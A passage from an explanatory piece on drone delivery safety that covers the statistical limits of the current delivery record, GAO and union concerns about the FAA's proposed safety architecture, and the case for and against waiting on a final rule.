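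Flight records can't yet show whether drone delivery is as safe as the trip to the shop. Even if none of those 2 million deliveries killed anyone, the rule of three shows only that the death rate is below one per 670,000 deliveries, with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that delivery is as safe as the trip would take about 42 million deliveries without a death.

Others are more concerned with the system around the drones. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Badgi (2026) argues that US leadership in autonomous aviation depends on getting the safety architecture right. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. TTD, the umbrella group for transport unions,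 told the FAA that it was worried about the private data services that would keep drones apart, and about how reliably these would coordinate with air traffic control.

Those who want the safety system settled first have the better argument on obstacles and reporting, where the proposal has specific gaps that the FAA could close without redesigning the rest. But Amazon already delivers by drone in several states under existing exemptions, so waiting for a final rule doesn't stop the flights, and it delays the proposed requirement to report each drone's flight hours and losses of control.
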